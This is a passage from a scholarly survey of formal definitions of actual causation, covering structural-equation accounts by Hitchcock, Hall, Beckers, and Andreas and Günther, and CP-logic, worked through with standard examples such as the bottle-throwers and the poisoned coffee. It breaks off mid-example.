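The more general setting also permits backtracking, which interventions rule out. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either, perhaps because the two only ever throw together. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Adding the actual context to the condition τ blocks this result, because Suzy then throws whatever Billy does. Adding only some of the earlier facts allows limited backtracking, so the user has to decide how much of the past to hold fixed.

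## Other definitions built on structural models

Halpern and Pearl's definitions all depend on a rule about which contingencies to permit. Several authors accept structural equations but want a different rule, and others want to do without contingencies.

### Hitchcock's active routes

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argued against Lewis's account and noted that his own strongly resembles Halpern and Pearl's. He rejected transitivity, the principle that if *a* causes *b* and *b* causes *c*, then *a* causes *c*, which Lewis's chains of dependence guarantee. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, yet intuitively it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the survival.

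A defender of chains might accept this result because chains give the right answer in cases of pre-emption. Hitchcock replies that the chains in those cases are much harder to see. In his example, a trainee assassin shoots Victim, and a supervisor would have shot if the trainee had not. The chain runs through the bullet in flight, so to see it one has to imagine that the trainee fires and the bullet vanishes in mid-air. It would be odd if people could spot causes through chains this obscure but miss them through chains as obvious as the hiker's.

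Hitchcock replaces the chain with an *active route*. A route is a sequence of variables from cause to effect, each of which appears in the equation for the next. It is active if the effect depends on the cause when every variable that lies between them but off the route is held at its actual value. One event caused another if an active route connects them. In the coffee story, the direct route from *A* (Assassin poisons) to *D* (Victim dies) does not include *B* (Backup poisons). With *B* held at 0, *D* depends on *A*, so Assassin's poisoning caused the death. In the simplest model of the hiker story, he survives if no boulder falls or if he ducks. Neither the direct route nor the route through the ducking is active, since without the boulder he survives whether or not he ducks. This result depends on which variables the model includes, because adding one for the boulder in flight and holding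 it at its actual value would make the route through the ducking active.

An active route always gives a cause on the modified definition too, because that definition allows any set of variables to be held at their actual values. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a spark lights two fuses, either of which will set off a charge. The explosion would not have happened without the spark, but neither route is active, because testing one fuse means keeping the other lit, and the charge then explodes anyway. Hitchcock also has a weaker test, meant for overdetermination, which lets variables off the route take non-actual values if those values alone would not change what happens along the route. This test counts the spark as a cause, along with the match and the lightning in the disjunctive fire. But it also counts the man who loaded *B*'s gun in the prisoner story, as the original definition did.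 Halpern and Pearl can object that the strict test misses a but-for cause and that the weaker one has the fault they repaired in 2005.

### Hall's reductions

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), objected to non-actual contingencies for a related reason. Suppose Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, which nobody has poisoned. If somebody had poisoned the coffee, Victim's survival would have depended on the antidote, so the updated definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival. Hall would allow only contingencies that remove something from what actually happened.

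Suppose we change some of the values that come from outside the model and let the equations determine the rest. If every variable then has either its actual value or its default value, the result is a *reduction* of the actual situation. *C* is a cause of *E* if *E* depends on *C* in the actual situation, or in some reduction where both still occur.

In the bottle story, suppose that Billy does not throw. Suzy's rock still hits, Billy's still does not, and the bottle still breaks, so every variable has its actual or default value. In this reduction the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. It depends on Billy's throw only if Suzy does not throw, but then Billy's rock hits the bottle, which is neither what happened nor the default. That situation is therefore not a reduction, and Billy's throw is not a cause. The antidote is not a cause either, because it matters only if there is poison in the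 coffee, and the loader's act is not a cause because it matters only if *B* shoots.

Hall's test requires a more detailed model than Halpern's. With the equation *B* = ¬*A*, no external change can disable Backup while Assassin still acts. The modeller has to add a variable *R* for Backup's readiness and write *B* = *R* ∧ ¬*A*. Setting *R* to 0 then gives a reduction in which the death depends on Assassin. Halpern's modified definition doesn't need *R* because it holds *B* fixed directly.

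The definition also makes causation relative to defaults. In *Actual Causation* (2022), Andreas and Günther doubt that causation depends on defaults. They follow the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, who argue that accounts with defaults still face counterexamples and invite new ones. Halpern can separate causation from normality by defining causes first and ranking situations by normality afterwards. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) restates Hall's definition in terms of CP-laws instead of structural equations and places it between pure production and pure dependence.

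### Production combined with dependence

Hitchcock, Hall, Halpern and Pearl all look for but-for dependence in suitably altered circumstances. In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens gave up that strategy and proposed building a definition from principles instead of adjusting it to one example after another. Their principles make dependence sufficient but not necessary for causation, and production necessary but not sufficient.

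Production works through the equations one step at a time. A fact *C* = *c* directly contributes to *E* = *e* if two things hold for some set of other actual facts:

- *C* = *c* and those facts together make *E*'s equation yield *e*, whatever values the remaining variables take.
- Those facts without *C* = *c* do not.

*C* = *c* produces *E* = *e* if a chain of direct contributions leads from one to the other. *C* = *c* is a cause of *E* = *e* if it produces *E* = *e* and some other value of *C* would not have produced *E* = *e*. The 2018 paper adds a time for every event to handle late pre-emption. Beckers and Vennekens (2017), in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, give a simpler version without timing.

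Beckers later realised, in the paper on counterfactual NESS, that production in this sense is Wright's NESS test. Bochman, who formalised the test with causal rules, had suggested a connection, but Beckers rejects Bochman's version of the test because it is not transitive and does not count every but-for cause as a cause. The Beckers–Vennekens definition thus adds to the NESS test a requirement that the cause make a difference, joining two approaches that Wright and others regard as opposed.

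The simpler version gives the wrong verdict on the coffee story. Assassin's poisoning produces the death, but holding back would also have produced it, by making Backup act. Since both values of *A* produce the death, the poisoning does not count as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens defended this verdict by appealing to probability, but Beckers later preferred to change the definition.

The counterfactual NESS definition also depends on how the outcome came about. *C* = *c* is a cause of *E* = *e* if it produces *E* = *e* along some path of intermediate variables, and some alternative value would not have produced *E* = *e* along that path or any part of it. Assassin's poisoning is a cause because it produces the death directly, whereas holding back would have produced it only by way of Backup, a different path. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason. It breaks the bottle by way of her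 hit, *SH*. If she had not thrown, *SH* would have been 0, Billy's rock would have hit, and the bottle would have broken by way of both *SH* and *BH*. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it contributes nothing to the outcome.

The phrase "or any part of it" matters if Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Her failure to throw then produces the shattering through *SH* and *BH*, so it is a cause under the plain NESS test. Had she thrown, she would have produced the shattering through *SH* alone, which is part of the same path. Her failure to throw is therefore not a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition.

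### What makes a set of facts sufficient

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, uses the same ideas to criticize Halpern and Pearl. Pearl first presented his account as a precise form of the NESS intuition, but he and Halpern later revised it mainly in response to examples. Beckers finds no sufficient set in the original and updated definitions, because they combine the cause with a contingency *W* = *w* that may never have happened, whereas the NESS test requires a set of actual conditions.

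Defining such a set requires deciding what else may vary while the set still guarantees the effect. Beckers distinguishes three notions, which give different answers for the two throws.

| Notion | *X* = *x* is sufficient for *Y* = *y* if | Suzy's throw, for the shattering | Billy's throw, for the shattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | setting *X* to *x* gives *Y* = *y* whatever values one gives all the other variables | no | no |
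| Strong | *X* = *x* is directly sufficient for some intermediate facts, these for further ones, and so on to *Y* = *y* | yes | no |
| Weak | setting *X* to *x* and leaving the other variables to their equations gives *Y* = *y* | yes | yes |

Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering. Billy's throw guarantees that one rock or the other will break the bottle, but it does not guarantee any particular step in between.

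Each notion of sufficiency can apply to all contexts or only to the actual one, which gives six kinds of sufficiency. "Necessary" can mean either that the set stops being sufficient when the cause takes a different value, or that it stops being sufficient when the cause is dropped from the set. The combinations give twelve definitions, some of them equivalent. One is Halpern's modified definition, which combines weak sufficiency in the actual context with the first reading of necessity. The cause and the frozen facts, all at their actual values, always yield the effect, and AC2(aᵐ) requires that they no longer do so when the cause takes a different value. Beckers therefore credits only the modified definition, among the three Halpern–Pearl definitions, with delivering what Pearl had promised.

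Beckers nevertheless prefers another of the twelve definitions, one that uses strong sufficiency. Under direct sufficiency, only variables in the effect's own equation can be causes, and under weak sufficiency across all contexts, Billy's throw is a cause. On Beckers's preferred definition, *X* = *x* causes *Y* = *y* if *X* = *x* and some actual facts *W* = *w* are together strongly sufficient for *Y* = *y* along a network of intermediate variables, and for some other value *x*′, *X* = *x*′ and *W* = *w* are not sufficient along that network or any part of it.

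Beckers compares this definition with Halpern and Pearl's using variations on the story of the prisoner, who dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* shoots. In every variation, *A* loads and *C* shoots. The variations differ in whether *B* shoots and whether one gunman's decision depends on the other's. The table shows whether *A*'s loading is a cause or, under the modified definition, part of one.

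| What *B* does | How the gunmen are linked | Updated | Modified | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not shoot | not linked | no | no | no |
| does not shoot | *C* shoots because *B* does not | yes | yes | no |
| does not shoot | *B* holds back because *C* shoots | yes | no | no |
| shoots | not linked | yes | yes | yes |
| shoots | *B* copies *C* | no | no | yes |
| shoots | *C* copies *B* | yes | yes | yes |

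On Beckers's definition, the loading is a cause exactly when somebody fires the loaded gun. On the other two, whether it is a cause depends on the link between the gunmen, even when the same people shoot. For the cases in which *B* does not shoot, Halpern can add the variable he uses for the original story, "*B* fires a loaded gun", and the loading is then no longer a cause on either definition. However, a modeller has to know to add this variable, and it does not help when *B* copies *C*.

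That case resembles an objection that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader shoots a victim, and the followers, who shoot whenever the leader does, fire at the same moment. Any one bullet would have killed. On the modified definition, only the leader's decision is a cause, because the victim would not have died without it and AC3 then excludes larger sets that contain it. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result", though they report that Halpern accepts it. One can defend the result by separating responsibility from causation, or by saying that the followers' acts were part of how the leader's decision took effect. But if the same people had decided independently, each shot would have been part of a cause, and it is hard to see why obeying a leader should change that.

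### Dependence in a simplified model

The definitions so far provide ways to ignore a backup. Few authors ask why anyone should care what would have happened without a backup that was in fact there. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from that question and derives a definition from how causal claims help people learn or communicate a model.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, generalizes structural models by allowing an equation to return several possible values. In an ordinary structural model, the values of a variable's *parents*, the variables in its equation, determine its value. In the generalized model, an effect depends on a cause if the effect *might* have been different had the cause been different.

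Suppose a researcher has tried every intervention in every context and built the simplest model that allows only the observed results. Some possible results may not have occurred yet, in which case the true model allows more results than the researcher's and may need fewer arrows. (An arrow runs from each parent to the variable whose equation mentions it.) The researcher should therefore take simplified models seriously too, though less seriously the more arrows they lack.

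One simplifies a model by deleting the arrow from a parent to a variable and letting the variable's equation return every value it could have returned for some value of that parent. No other path may connect the two variables, so that the deletion cuts off the parent's influence. The actual values of the remaining parents must still determine the variable's actual value. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *Y* = *y* if *Y* = *y* depends on *X* = *x* in the original model or in some model simplified this way.

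In the bottle model, one may delete the arrow from *BH* to *BS*, because Suzy's hit alone is enough for the bottle to break. Under the new equation, the bottle breaks if *SH* is 1 and may or may not break if *SH* is 0. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. The only other arrow one may delete runs from *BT* to *BH*. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering does not depend on it in the original model and either deletion cuts its only path to the bottle.

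A listener who learns that *Y* depends on *X* also learns that some path of arrows leads from *X* to *Y*, and can discard every model without one. The claim that *X* caused *Y* is weaker than the claim that *Y* depended on *X*, because it requires only dependence in some simplification of the true model. Beckers argues that the causal claim is the weakest claim about dependence that could still refute everything the listener has so far considered possible.

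This approach rejects Halpern and Pearl's contingencies and their practice of testing a definition against intuitions, but it still relies partly on examples. Beckers grants that a definition of actual causation must give defensible verdicts on the familiar cases, and argues that this one does because it agrees with the 2021 definition on all the examples in the 2021 paper. Beckers mentions that the two definitions can differ when Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for Suzy's accuracy, the older definition makes her failure to throw a cause of the shattering, and the new one does not. Halpern could reply that his own test serves a purpose, because freezing facts reproduces how people defend a causal claim when they point out that Billy's rock never hit. An ordinary speaker is more likely to recognise that practice than the search through simplified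 models.

### Removing information and restoring the effect

Andreas and Günther object to testing for causation by supposing that the cause was absent. They instead delete information about what happened until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurred, then put the cause back and check whether the effect follows.

In their 2022 version a model consists of a set of equations *M* and a set *V* of facts saying which events occurred and which did not. If *c* and *e* both occurred, *c* is a cause of *e* under two further conditions:

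- Some smaller set of facts *V*′ leaves *e* open, and setting *c* to true then makes *e* true, even if one also holds any of the actual facts in place by intervention.
- No smaller set of facts without *c* leaves *e* open and makes *e* true when one sets *c* to false.

The disjunctive fire shows the appeal of the method. With all the facts deleted, the equation *FF* = *L* ∨ *MD* leaves open whether the forest burns. Adding the match makes it burn, so the match is a cause by itself, not just part of one as on the modified definition, and this result doesn't require supposing that the lightning was absent. In the bottle story, the only fact kept is that Billy's rock did not hit. Adding Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, but adding Billy's does not, because his throw could break it only if his rock hit.

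Andreas and Günther say that Halpern and Pearl need contingencies to handle pre-emption, but that contingencies give the wrong verdict on switches, which change only the route to an outcome. Andreas and Günther's own test does not count Assassin's deed as a cause in the plain model of the coffee story. The equations *B* = ¬*A* and *D* = *A* ∨ *B* make Victim die whatever Assassin does, so no deletion of facts leaves the death open. As with Hall's definition, the modeller has to add Backup's readiness as a separate variable for the deed to count as a cause. Andreas and Günther also concede that the 2022 version counts the needless antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, because the case has the same structure as overdetermination.

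Their 2025 version handles the second problem with a condition about defaults. It deletes no more than it must to leave both the cause and the effect open, and it may delete a fact unconnected with the cause only if that fact is deviant. The lightning may therefore be deleted but the absence of poison may not, so the match still counts as a cause and the antidote does not. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, objects that this shifts the problem to cases of pre-emption. If having a backup is the default, the backup may not be deleted, and the event that pre-empted it no longer counts as a cause.

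Beckers also proves that the 2025 version is equivalent to a counterfactual one. One can replace the requirement that the remaining facts and equations leave *c* and *e* open with the requirement that they do not make *e* true when *c* is set to false. The main step uses the definition's condition that the remaining facts and equations make *e* true when *c* is true. If they also made *e* true when *c* was false, they would make *e* true whatever *c* was, so *e* would not be open.

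Andreas and Günther could say that their version still better explains why something is a cause, even if the verdicts never differ. Beckers replies that their case against counterfactual accounts rests on verdicts, and a counterfactual account can now deliver the same ones. Halpern and Pearl can use this reply to defend counterfactual tests in general, but not their own, because the counterfactual test equivalent to Andreas and Günther's version requires only that the effect no longer be guaranteed without the cause, while AC2 requires a contingency in which the effect definitely fails to occur.

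## CP-logic: causes found in the course of events

Every definition in the last two sections takes structural equations as its input. Vennekens (2011), in *Actual causation in CP-logic*, argues that this is a mistake. If a friend doubts that dropping a glass makes it break, the obvious response is to hold up an unbroken glass and let go. The friend then sees the world change from a state with a whole glass to one with a broken glass. The equation *Break* = *Drop* leaves out this change. It only specifies which final states are possible, namely one in which somebody dropped the glass and it broke, and one in which neither happened.

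A question about actual causation always comes with a story, and a story is a sequence of such changes. Vennekens therefore wants a formal language in which stories are objects. CP-logic (causal probabilistic logic) is such a language. Its treatment of stories comes from the statistician Glenn Shafer, who represented causal systems as trees of possible histories.

Vennekens's second complaint concerns defaults. A detective wants to know why the victim is dead, not why the victim was ever alive. In a structural model, a variable for being alive and a variable for being dead are interchangeable, since each is the other with its values swapped. In CP-logic, as in any logic program, an atom is false by default, so a modeller who uses the atom *dead* rather than *alive* makes being alive the default.

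### Laws, trees and branches

A CP-law has the form

(*A*₁ : α₁) ∨ … ∨ (*A*ₙ : αₙ) ← φ

If the condition φ holds, an event takes place that makes at most one of the atoms true, and αᵢ is the probability that it is *A*ᵢ. The probabilities add up to at most 1, and whatever is missing is the chance that the event has no visible result. Vennekens's example is a baseball player who swings at a ball:

(*hit* : 0.25) ∨ (*miss* : 0.75) ← *swing*

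A law without a condition describes an event that happens whatever else happens. If a law has only one possible result, with probability 1, CP-logic leaves out the number, so the law looks just like a rule of an ordinary logic program.

A set of such laws generates a probability tree. At the root, all internal atoms are false, and the exogenous atoms have the values given by the context. One picks a law whose condition holds and lets it fire. The node gets one child for each possible result, and in each child the corresponding atom becomes true. One repeats this from every child, using each law at most once on any path, until no law can fire. A branch is a path from the root to an end point, and it records which laws fired, in what order and with what result. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

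Atoms in a tree can switch from false to true but never back. Vennekens and colleagues discuss a patient whose pneumonia clears up but leaves permanent lung damage. If an atom means "has pneumonia", the laws make lung damage without pneumonia impossible. The modeller therefore has to read the atom as "has had pneumonia at some point" or use a separate atom for each day.

In return, the laws may be cyclic. In an infected patient, for example, the infection causes pneumonia with probability 0.4 or angina with probability 0.1, pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2, and angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3. An acyclic structural model cannot contain both of the last two laws. The tree can include both, because neither disease can appear until something else has caused one of them. The patient gets both diseases with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11.

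At most nodes several laws could fire next, so one set of laws usually has many trees. Vennekens and colleagues prove that, for a given context, all these trees assign the same probabilities to the final states. Vennekens thinks this theorem explains why structural models have done so well without representing change. People who only want to predict the final state, or how an intervention would change it, can ignore the order of events.

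### Why a negated condition has to wait

The theorem would fail if a law could fire as soon as its condition happened to be true. Vennekens and colleagues show this with two laws about a patient who has pneumonia:

- (*treatment* : 0.95) ← *pneumonia*
- (*fever* : 0.7) ← *pneumonia* ∧ ¬*treatment*

At the start the patient has not been treated, so ¬*treatment* is true in the plain sense. If the second law fires first, the chance of a fever is 0.7. If the first law fires first, the second can fire only in the 5 per cent of cases in which the patient goes untreated, and the chance of a fever is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The tree in which the second law fires first also contains a branch on which untreated pneumonia causes a fever and the patient then receives treatment, so the law's condition is false by the end of the branch.

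In CP-logic, ¬*A* means "*A* can no longer become true", which excludes that tree. To check this at a node, one starts with the atoms that are already true and repeatedly adds any atom that some law could still produce from the atoms collected so far, until there are no more to add. The resulting set is an overestimate of what may yet happen, and ¬*A* holds at the node if *A* is not in the set. At the start of the medical example, the first law can still produce *treatment*, so the fever law can't fire until the first law has. Similarly, in the coffee story, Backup can't react to Assassin's failure to act until Assassin's chance to act has passed.

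Vennekens and colleagues call this an assumption about the processes one wants to model, and they admit that it can be false. Fever is an early symptom of pneumonia, so the tree they exclude might describe a real ward better than the one they keep. They prove that any tree that respects the order of time satisfies the assumption if the atoms refer to definite times and every negated condition refers to an earlier time than the law's result. This is the case, for example, if the doctor decides on treatment at admission and the fever appears the next morning. In other cases the modeller has to make sure that the assumption holds.

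### One set of laws, two trees

Vennekens's version of the bottle story, which goes back to Hall, gives the children imperfect aim. Suzy breaks the bottle with probability 0.9 if she throws, and Billy with probability 0.8:

- (*shatters* : 0.9) ← *throws*(*Suzy*)
- (*shatters* : 0.8) ← *throws*(*Billy*)

Both throw, and the laws do not determine whose rock reaches the bottle first, so there are two trees, one for each order in which the two laws can fire. The bottle stays whole only if both rocks miss, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It therefore breaks with probability 0.98 in either tree, but who breaks it can depend on the tree.

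| Whose throw is accurate | Probability | Who breaks the bottle if Suzy's rock arrives first | Who breaks it if Billy's rock arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.72 | Suzy | Billy |
| only Suzy's | 0.18 | Suzy | Suzy |
| only Billy's | 0.08 | Billy | Billy |
| neither | 0.02 | nobody | nobody |

Suzy has a 90 per cent chance of breaking the bottle if her rock arrives first and an 18 per cent chance if Billy's does. The familiar story, in which both throws are accurate and Suzy's rock arrives first, is a single branch of the first tree.

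Vennekens, and later Gelfond and colleagues, object to writing the order of arrival into the causal model, as Halpern and Pearl do with their equation for Billy's hit. If Billy's rock arrives first, CP-logic uses the same laws but a different branch. Halpern pointed out that a structural model can also represent the order, but a branch in CP-logic always includes it.

### The definition of 2011

The definition is still essentially a but-for test. The candidate counts as a cause if the effect would not have occurred had something prevented the candidate and everything else gone as it did. The branch is used to decide which laws "everything else" covers. Let *T* be the set of laws, *b* the branch that describes the story, *C* the candidate and *E* the effect, both true at the end of *b*.

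1. Find the point on *b* at which *E* first becomes true.
2. Keep the laws that fired up to that point, including the one that produced *E*, and the laws that had by then become impossible. Discard every law that had not fired yet but still could.
3. Replace each law that fired by a law that produces its actual result with certainty.
4. Remove *C* from the head of every law that could produce it. If *C* comes from outside the model, set it to false at the root.
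5. *C* is an actual cause of *E* in *b* if *E* has probability 0 under the laws that result.

In the bottle story, *shatters* becomes true when Suzy's law fires. Billy's law has not fired at that point, although it still could, so step 2 discards it. Step 3 turns Suzy's law into *shatters* ← *throws*(*Suzy*). No other remaining law can make *shatters* true, so the bottle would not shatter without her throw. It would still shatter without Billy's, so only Suzy's throw is a cause. Halpern and Pearl reach the same verdict, but this analysis uses no variable for a hit and no search through contingencies.

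Vennekens calls the reason for discarding Billy's law "blindingly obvious". The bottle had already shattered when his rock arrived, and nobody can cause what is already the case. This reason covers laws that fire after the effect, but not laws that never fire. For those, Beckers and Vennekens (2012), in *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, argue that when we imagine the story without *C*, every difference from what actually happened should be due to the absence of *C*. A law that was still free to fire when *E* occurred was free to fire with *C* present. If it fires in the imagined story but not in the actual one, the absence of *C* does not account for the difference, so the law must be discarded. A law that had become impossible should be kept, because *C* itself may have made it impossible. For example, Backup stands down because Assassin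 has acted, so a story in which Assassin does not act should still include Backup.

The definition also covers omissions as causes and events that did not happen as effects. To test whether a doctor's failure to treat a patient caused the death, one adds a law that makes the treatment happen and checks whether the patient still dies. To find out what prevented a death, one needs a moment at which the non-death "occurs", and Vennekens chooses the first node at which death is no longer possible.

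CP-logic lets only one law fire at a time, which is awkward for the disjunctive forest fire. If the lightning and the match each have their own law, one of them must come first in any branch, and the definition then makes that one the sole cause even though they play the same role in the story. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* suggests writing three laws for an effect with two sufficient conditions, one for each condition alone and one for both together. If the joint law starts the fire, step 2 discards the other two laws. The joint law cannot fire if either the lightning or the match is missing, so both count as causes. The third law is logically redundant but changes which events count as causes, so the modeller needs to know whether the lightning and the match really acted together.

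When we know the final state but not the full course of events, Vennekens considers every branch that ends in that state. *C* is a *possible* actual cause of *E* if it is an actual cause in at least one of these branches, and a *certain* one if it is an actual cause in all of them. If we know only that both children threw and the bottle broke, each throw is a possible cause but not a certain one. This seems right, and Halpern and Pearl's simplest model of the bottle contains no more information than that. Vennekens wrote a small Prolog program that computes both notions by searching the branches, and warns that the search would not scale beyond textbook-sized examples.

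According to Vennekens, the definition also does not count a bodyguard as having saved someone whom nobody had poisoned, and it gives the right answer when a threat cancels itself. Vennekens says it cannot handle Halpern and Pearl's railway switch, because the default value of the train's arrival changes partway through the example.

### A backup that might not act

The coffee story is harder for this definition than the bottle story. Its laws are *assassin*, *backup* ← ¬*assassin* and *death* ← *assassin* ∨ *backup*. Once Assassin has acted, Backup's law is impossible, so step 2 keeps it. If Assassin's deed is then removed, Backup acts and Victim still dies, so the definition does not count the deed as a cause. Halpern and Pearl say that it is a cause, and nearly everyone else would agree.

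Beckers and Vennekens accept the verdict and blame the model. In it, Backup is certain to act, and they suspect that people who hear the story do not believe this. Backup might oversleep, or lose his nerve. A realistic model would give him some probability *r* of going through with it:

(*backup* : *r*) ← ¬*assassin*

They also changed the last step of the definition to handle such cases. The 2011 version requires *E* to have probability 0 without *C*. With an unreliable Backup, death without Assassin still has probability *r*, so if there is even a small chance that Backup would have acted, Assassin doesn't count as a cause. The 2012 version requires only that *E* have a probability below 1 without *C*, so Assassin is a cause whenever *r* is less than 1. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* gives a reason for the weaker requirement. Backup never got the chance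 to act, so the story contains no fact about what he would have done.

Two further examples are meant to show that intuition is a poor guide when the backup is certain. In the first, Barcelona leads the league by four points with one match to play, and a win is worth three points. Barcelona wins the match, but most people would deny that this win made it champion, since the title was already safe. In the second, a doctor gives a lethal injection to a patient who was certain to die within three months. People disagree about whether the injection was a cause of the patient's dying within three months. Beckers and Vennekens hold that both cases have the same form as the coffee story, and they attribute the difference in our judgments to our moral interest in doctors and assassins. They compare it to moral luck, where we judge one of two equally reckless drivers more harshly because a child happened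 not to jump out of the way. They conclude that a formal definition should answer the factual question consistently and leave the moral one aside.

The football example is less persuasive than it looks. Barcelona's lead had secured the title before the last match began, so winning that match could not secure it. But when Assassin poisoned the cup, nothing had killed Victim or begun to kill him. A defender of the ordinary verdict can therefore agree about the football and still insist that Assassin caused the death. The point about unreliable backups is stronger, but it has the strange consequence that Assassin is a cause if Backup would have acted with probability 0.999 and is not one if the probability is 1.

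### Definitions as choices about laws

The next step makes the jump less strange by turning the answer into a matter of degree. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* treats a definition of actual causation as two decisions about the laws, given a story *b*, a candidate *C* and an effect *E*. Some laws are *irrelevant*, and one deletes them. Others are *intrinsic*, and one fixes them at the result they actually had. All remaining laws keep their probabilities. If *Irr* is the set of irrelevant laws, *Int* the set of intrinsic ones and *Int*ᵇ the intrinsic laws with their results fixed, the new set of laws is

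*T*′ = [*T* \ (*Irr* ∪ *Int*)] ∪ *Int*ᵇ

*C* is an actual cause of *E* if *P*(¬*E* | do(¬*C*)) > 0 under *T*′, where do(¬*C*) means preventing *C* by removing it from the heads of the laws. This probability can serve as a measure of how important the cause was.

Plain but-for dependence is the simplest case, in which no law is irrelevant and every law that fired is intrinsic. The 2012 definition adds that laws are irrelevant if they had not fired when the effect occurred but still could. Hall supplied the other two cases. In 2004 Hall argued that no single definition fits all the examples and that there are two concepts of causation, dependence and production. Hall uses neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and lines show which circles make others fire or keep them from firing. *C* produces *E* if a path of firing neurons leads from *C* to *E*. Beckers and Vennekens get the same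 verdicts by ignoring every law that had not fired before the effect and every law whose result was already true when it fired.

Hall's 2007 definition, which tests for dependence in reductions of the actual situation, takes more work because there may be many reductions. Beckers and Vennekens replace them with a single test, in which a law is intrinsic if it fired and any other outcome would have either prevented *C* or *E* or led to something that did not actually happen. They prove that this test agrees with Hall's for what they call simple stories, which they say include all the usual examples, among them pre-emption, overdetermination and switches. A story in which *C* brings about both *A* and *B*, and each of these suffices for *E*, need not be simple. Neither *A* nor *B* is indispensable, but at least one of them has to occur, and a test that looks at laws one by one cannot express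 that.

The example they use to compare the four has two would-be killers besides Assassin. Assassin poisons Victim's main course, and Victim dies just before dessert. Murderer has independently poisoned the dessert. Backup would have stepped in, with probability *r*, if Assassin had not acted. The laws are:

- (*assassin* : *p*)
- (*murderer* : *q*)
- (*backup* : *r*) ← ¬*assassin*
- *dies* ← *assassin*
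- *dies* ← *backup*
- *dies* ← *murderer*

In each case, the degree to which Assassin caused the death is the probability that Victim survives if Assassin is prevented from acting. A high probability means that the death depended heavily on Assassin. The last column assumes that Murderer poisoned the dessert with probability *q* = 0.5 and that Backup would have acted with probability *r* = 0.2.

| Definition | Laws to delete | Laws to fix at their actual result | Victim's chance of survival without Assassin | With *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2 |
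|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | both of Backup's laws; death from the dessert | all that fired | 1 | 1 |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2012) | death from the dessert | all that fired | 1 − *r* | 0.8 |
| Hall (2007) | none | only those the story cannot do without | (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) | 0.4 |
| Dependence | none | all that fired | 0 | 0 |

The production definition leaves out Backup and the dessert because neither had any part in the actual death. Once Assassin is removed, nothing remains that could kill Victim.

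The 2012 definition ignores only the dessert. Victim would have eaten it later, so the law that makes it deadly could still fire when Victim died. The definition keeps Backup's laws because Assassin's action had made them impossible. Without Assassin, Victim survives unless Backup acts, so the probability of survival is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Hall's definition keeps the dessert as well, but it does not insist that Murderer poisoned it. Assassin could have killed Victim just the same if Murderer had stayed at home, so Murderer's law is not intrinsic and goes back to being a gamble with probability *q*. Victim survives only if Murderer and Backup both fail to act, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. (Beckers and Vennekens gloss this value as the probability that Victim will die, which must be a slip, since their definition and their formula both give the probability of survival.)

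Dependence keeps the poisoned dessert exactly as it was. Victim eats it and dies whether or not Assassin acts, so nothing depended on Assassin.

If Backup is certain to act (*r* = 1), the two middle values fall to 0 and only production still counts Assassin as a cause. The verdict is the same as in the coffee story, but here the 2012 value shrinks gradually as *r* approaches 1. The probability *r* also replaces the readiness variable that Hall's own method needed in that story.

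Beckers and Vennekens do not choose among the four numbers. They suggest that the four numbers are relevant to different questions, which might matter to someone assigning responsibility, trying to understand Assassin's state of mind, or trying to reduce murders. A police force planning for next year should indeed worry about Murderer and Backup. But a coroner who wants to know what killed Victim will hardly accept 0.4 as an answer, and the probability that the dessert was poisoned is irrelevant to that question. Production's 1 is the only number in the table that looks right for it.

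The framework does have an advantage whichever of its instances one chooses. Hall's original definitions covered only deterministic stories, and Hall denied that omissions could be causes. Once restated as choices about CP-laws, the definitions also apply to chancy events and omissions. Beckers and Vennekens (2016), in *A general framework for defining and extending actual causation using CP-logic*, also add the influence of normality, which Halpern and Hitchcock had brought into structural models by ranking situations from more to less normal. A year earlier, Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, had objected that a ranking alone runs into difficulties with more complex examples, and had used probabilities instead.

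### Causes without a counterfactual test

Even production is defined by a counterfactual test in this framework: one removes the laws that had no part in the effect, prevents the candidate cause and checks whether the effect disappears. Marc Denecker, Bart Bogaerts and Vennekens decided that the test was unnecessary, because if a formal object already describes the process that led to the outcome, one can look for the causes in it directly. Their *Causal reasoning in a logic with possible causal process semantics* (2018) introduces a new language in the CP-logic family that treats both causal mechanisms and the processes they give rise to as formal objects, and defines several notions of actual causation on those processes. They called the approach regularity-theoretic in 2018, which places it in the tradition of Hume's first definition of a cause, and in 2019 they described its notions as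 forms of production.

They argue that disputes over examples often come from knowledge that the formal model leaves out. One needs to know which mechanisms exist, what triggers each of them and what can make it fail. Two poisons illustrate the point. Suppose that a victim has taken both arsenic and strychnine, and that either would be fatal alone. One natural equation is

*Death* = *Arsenic* ∨ *Strychnine*

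Now suppose that arsenic keeps strychnine from working. The equation one would like to write is

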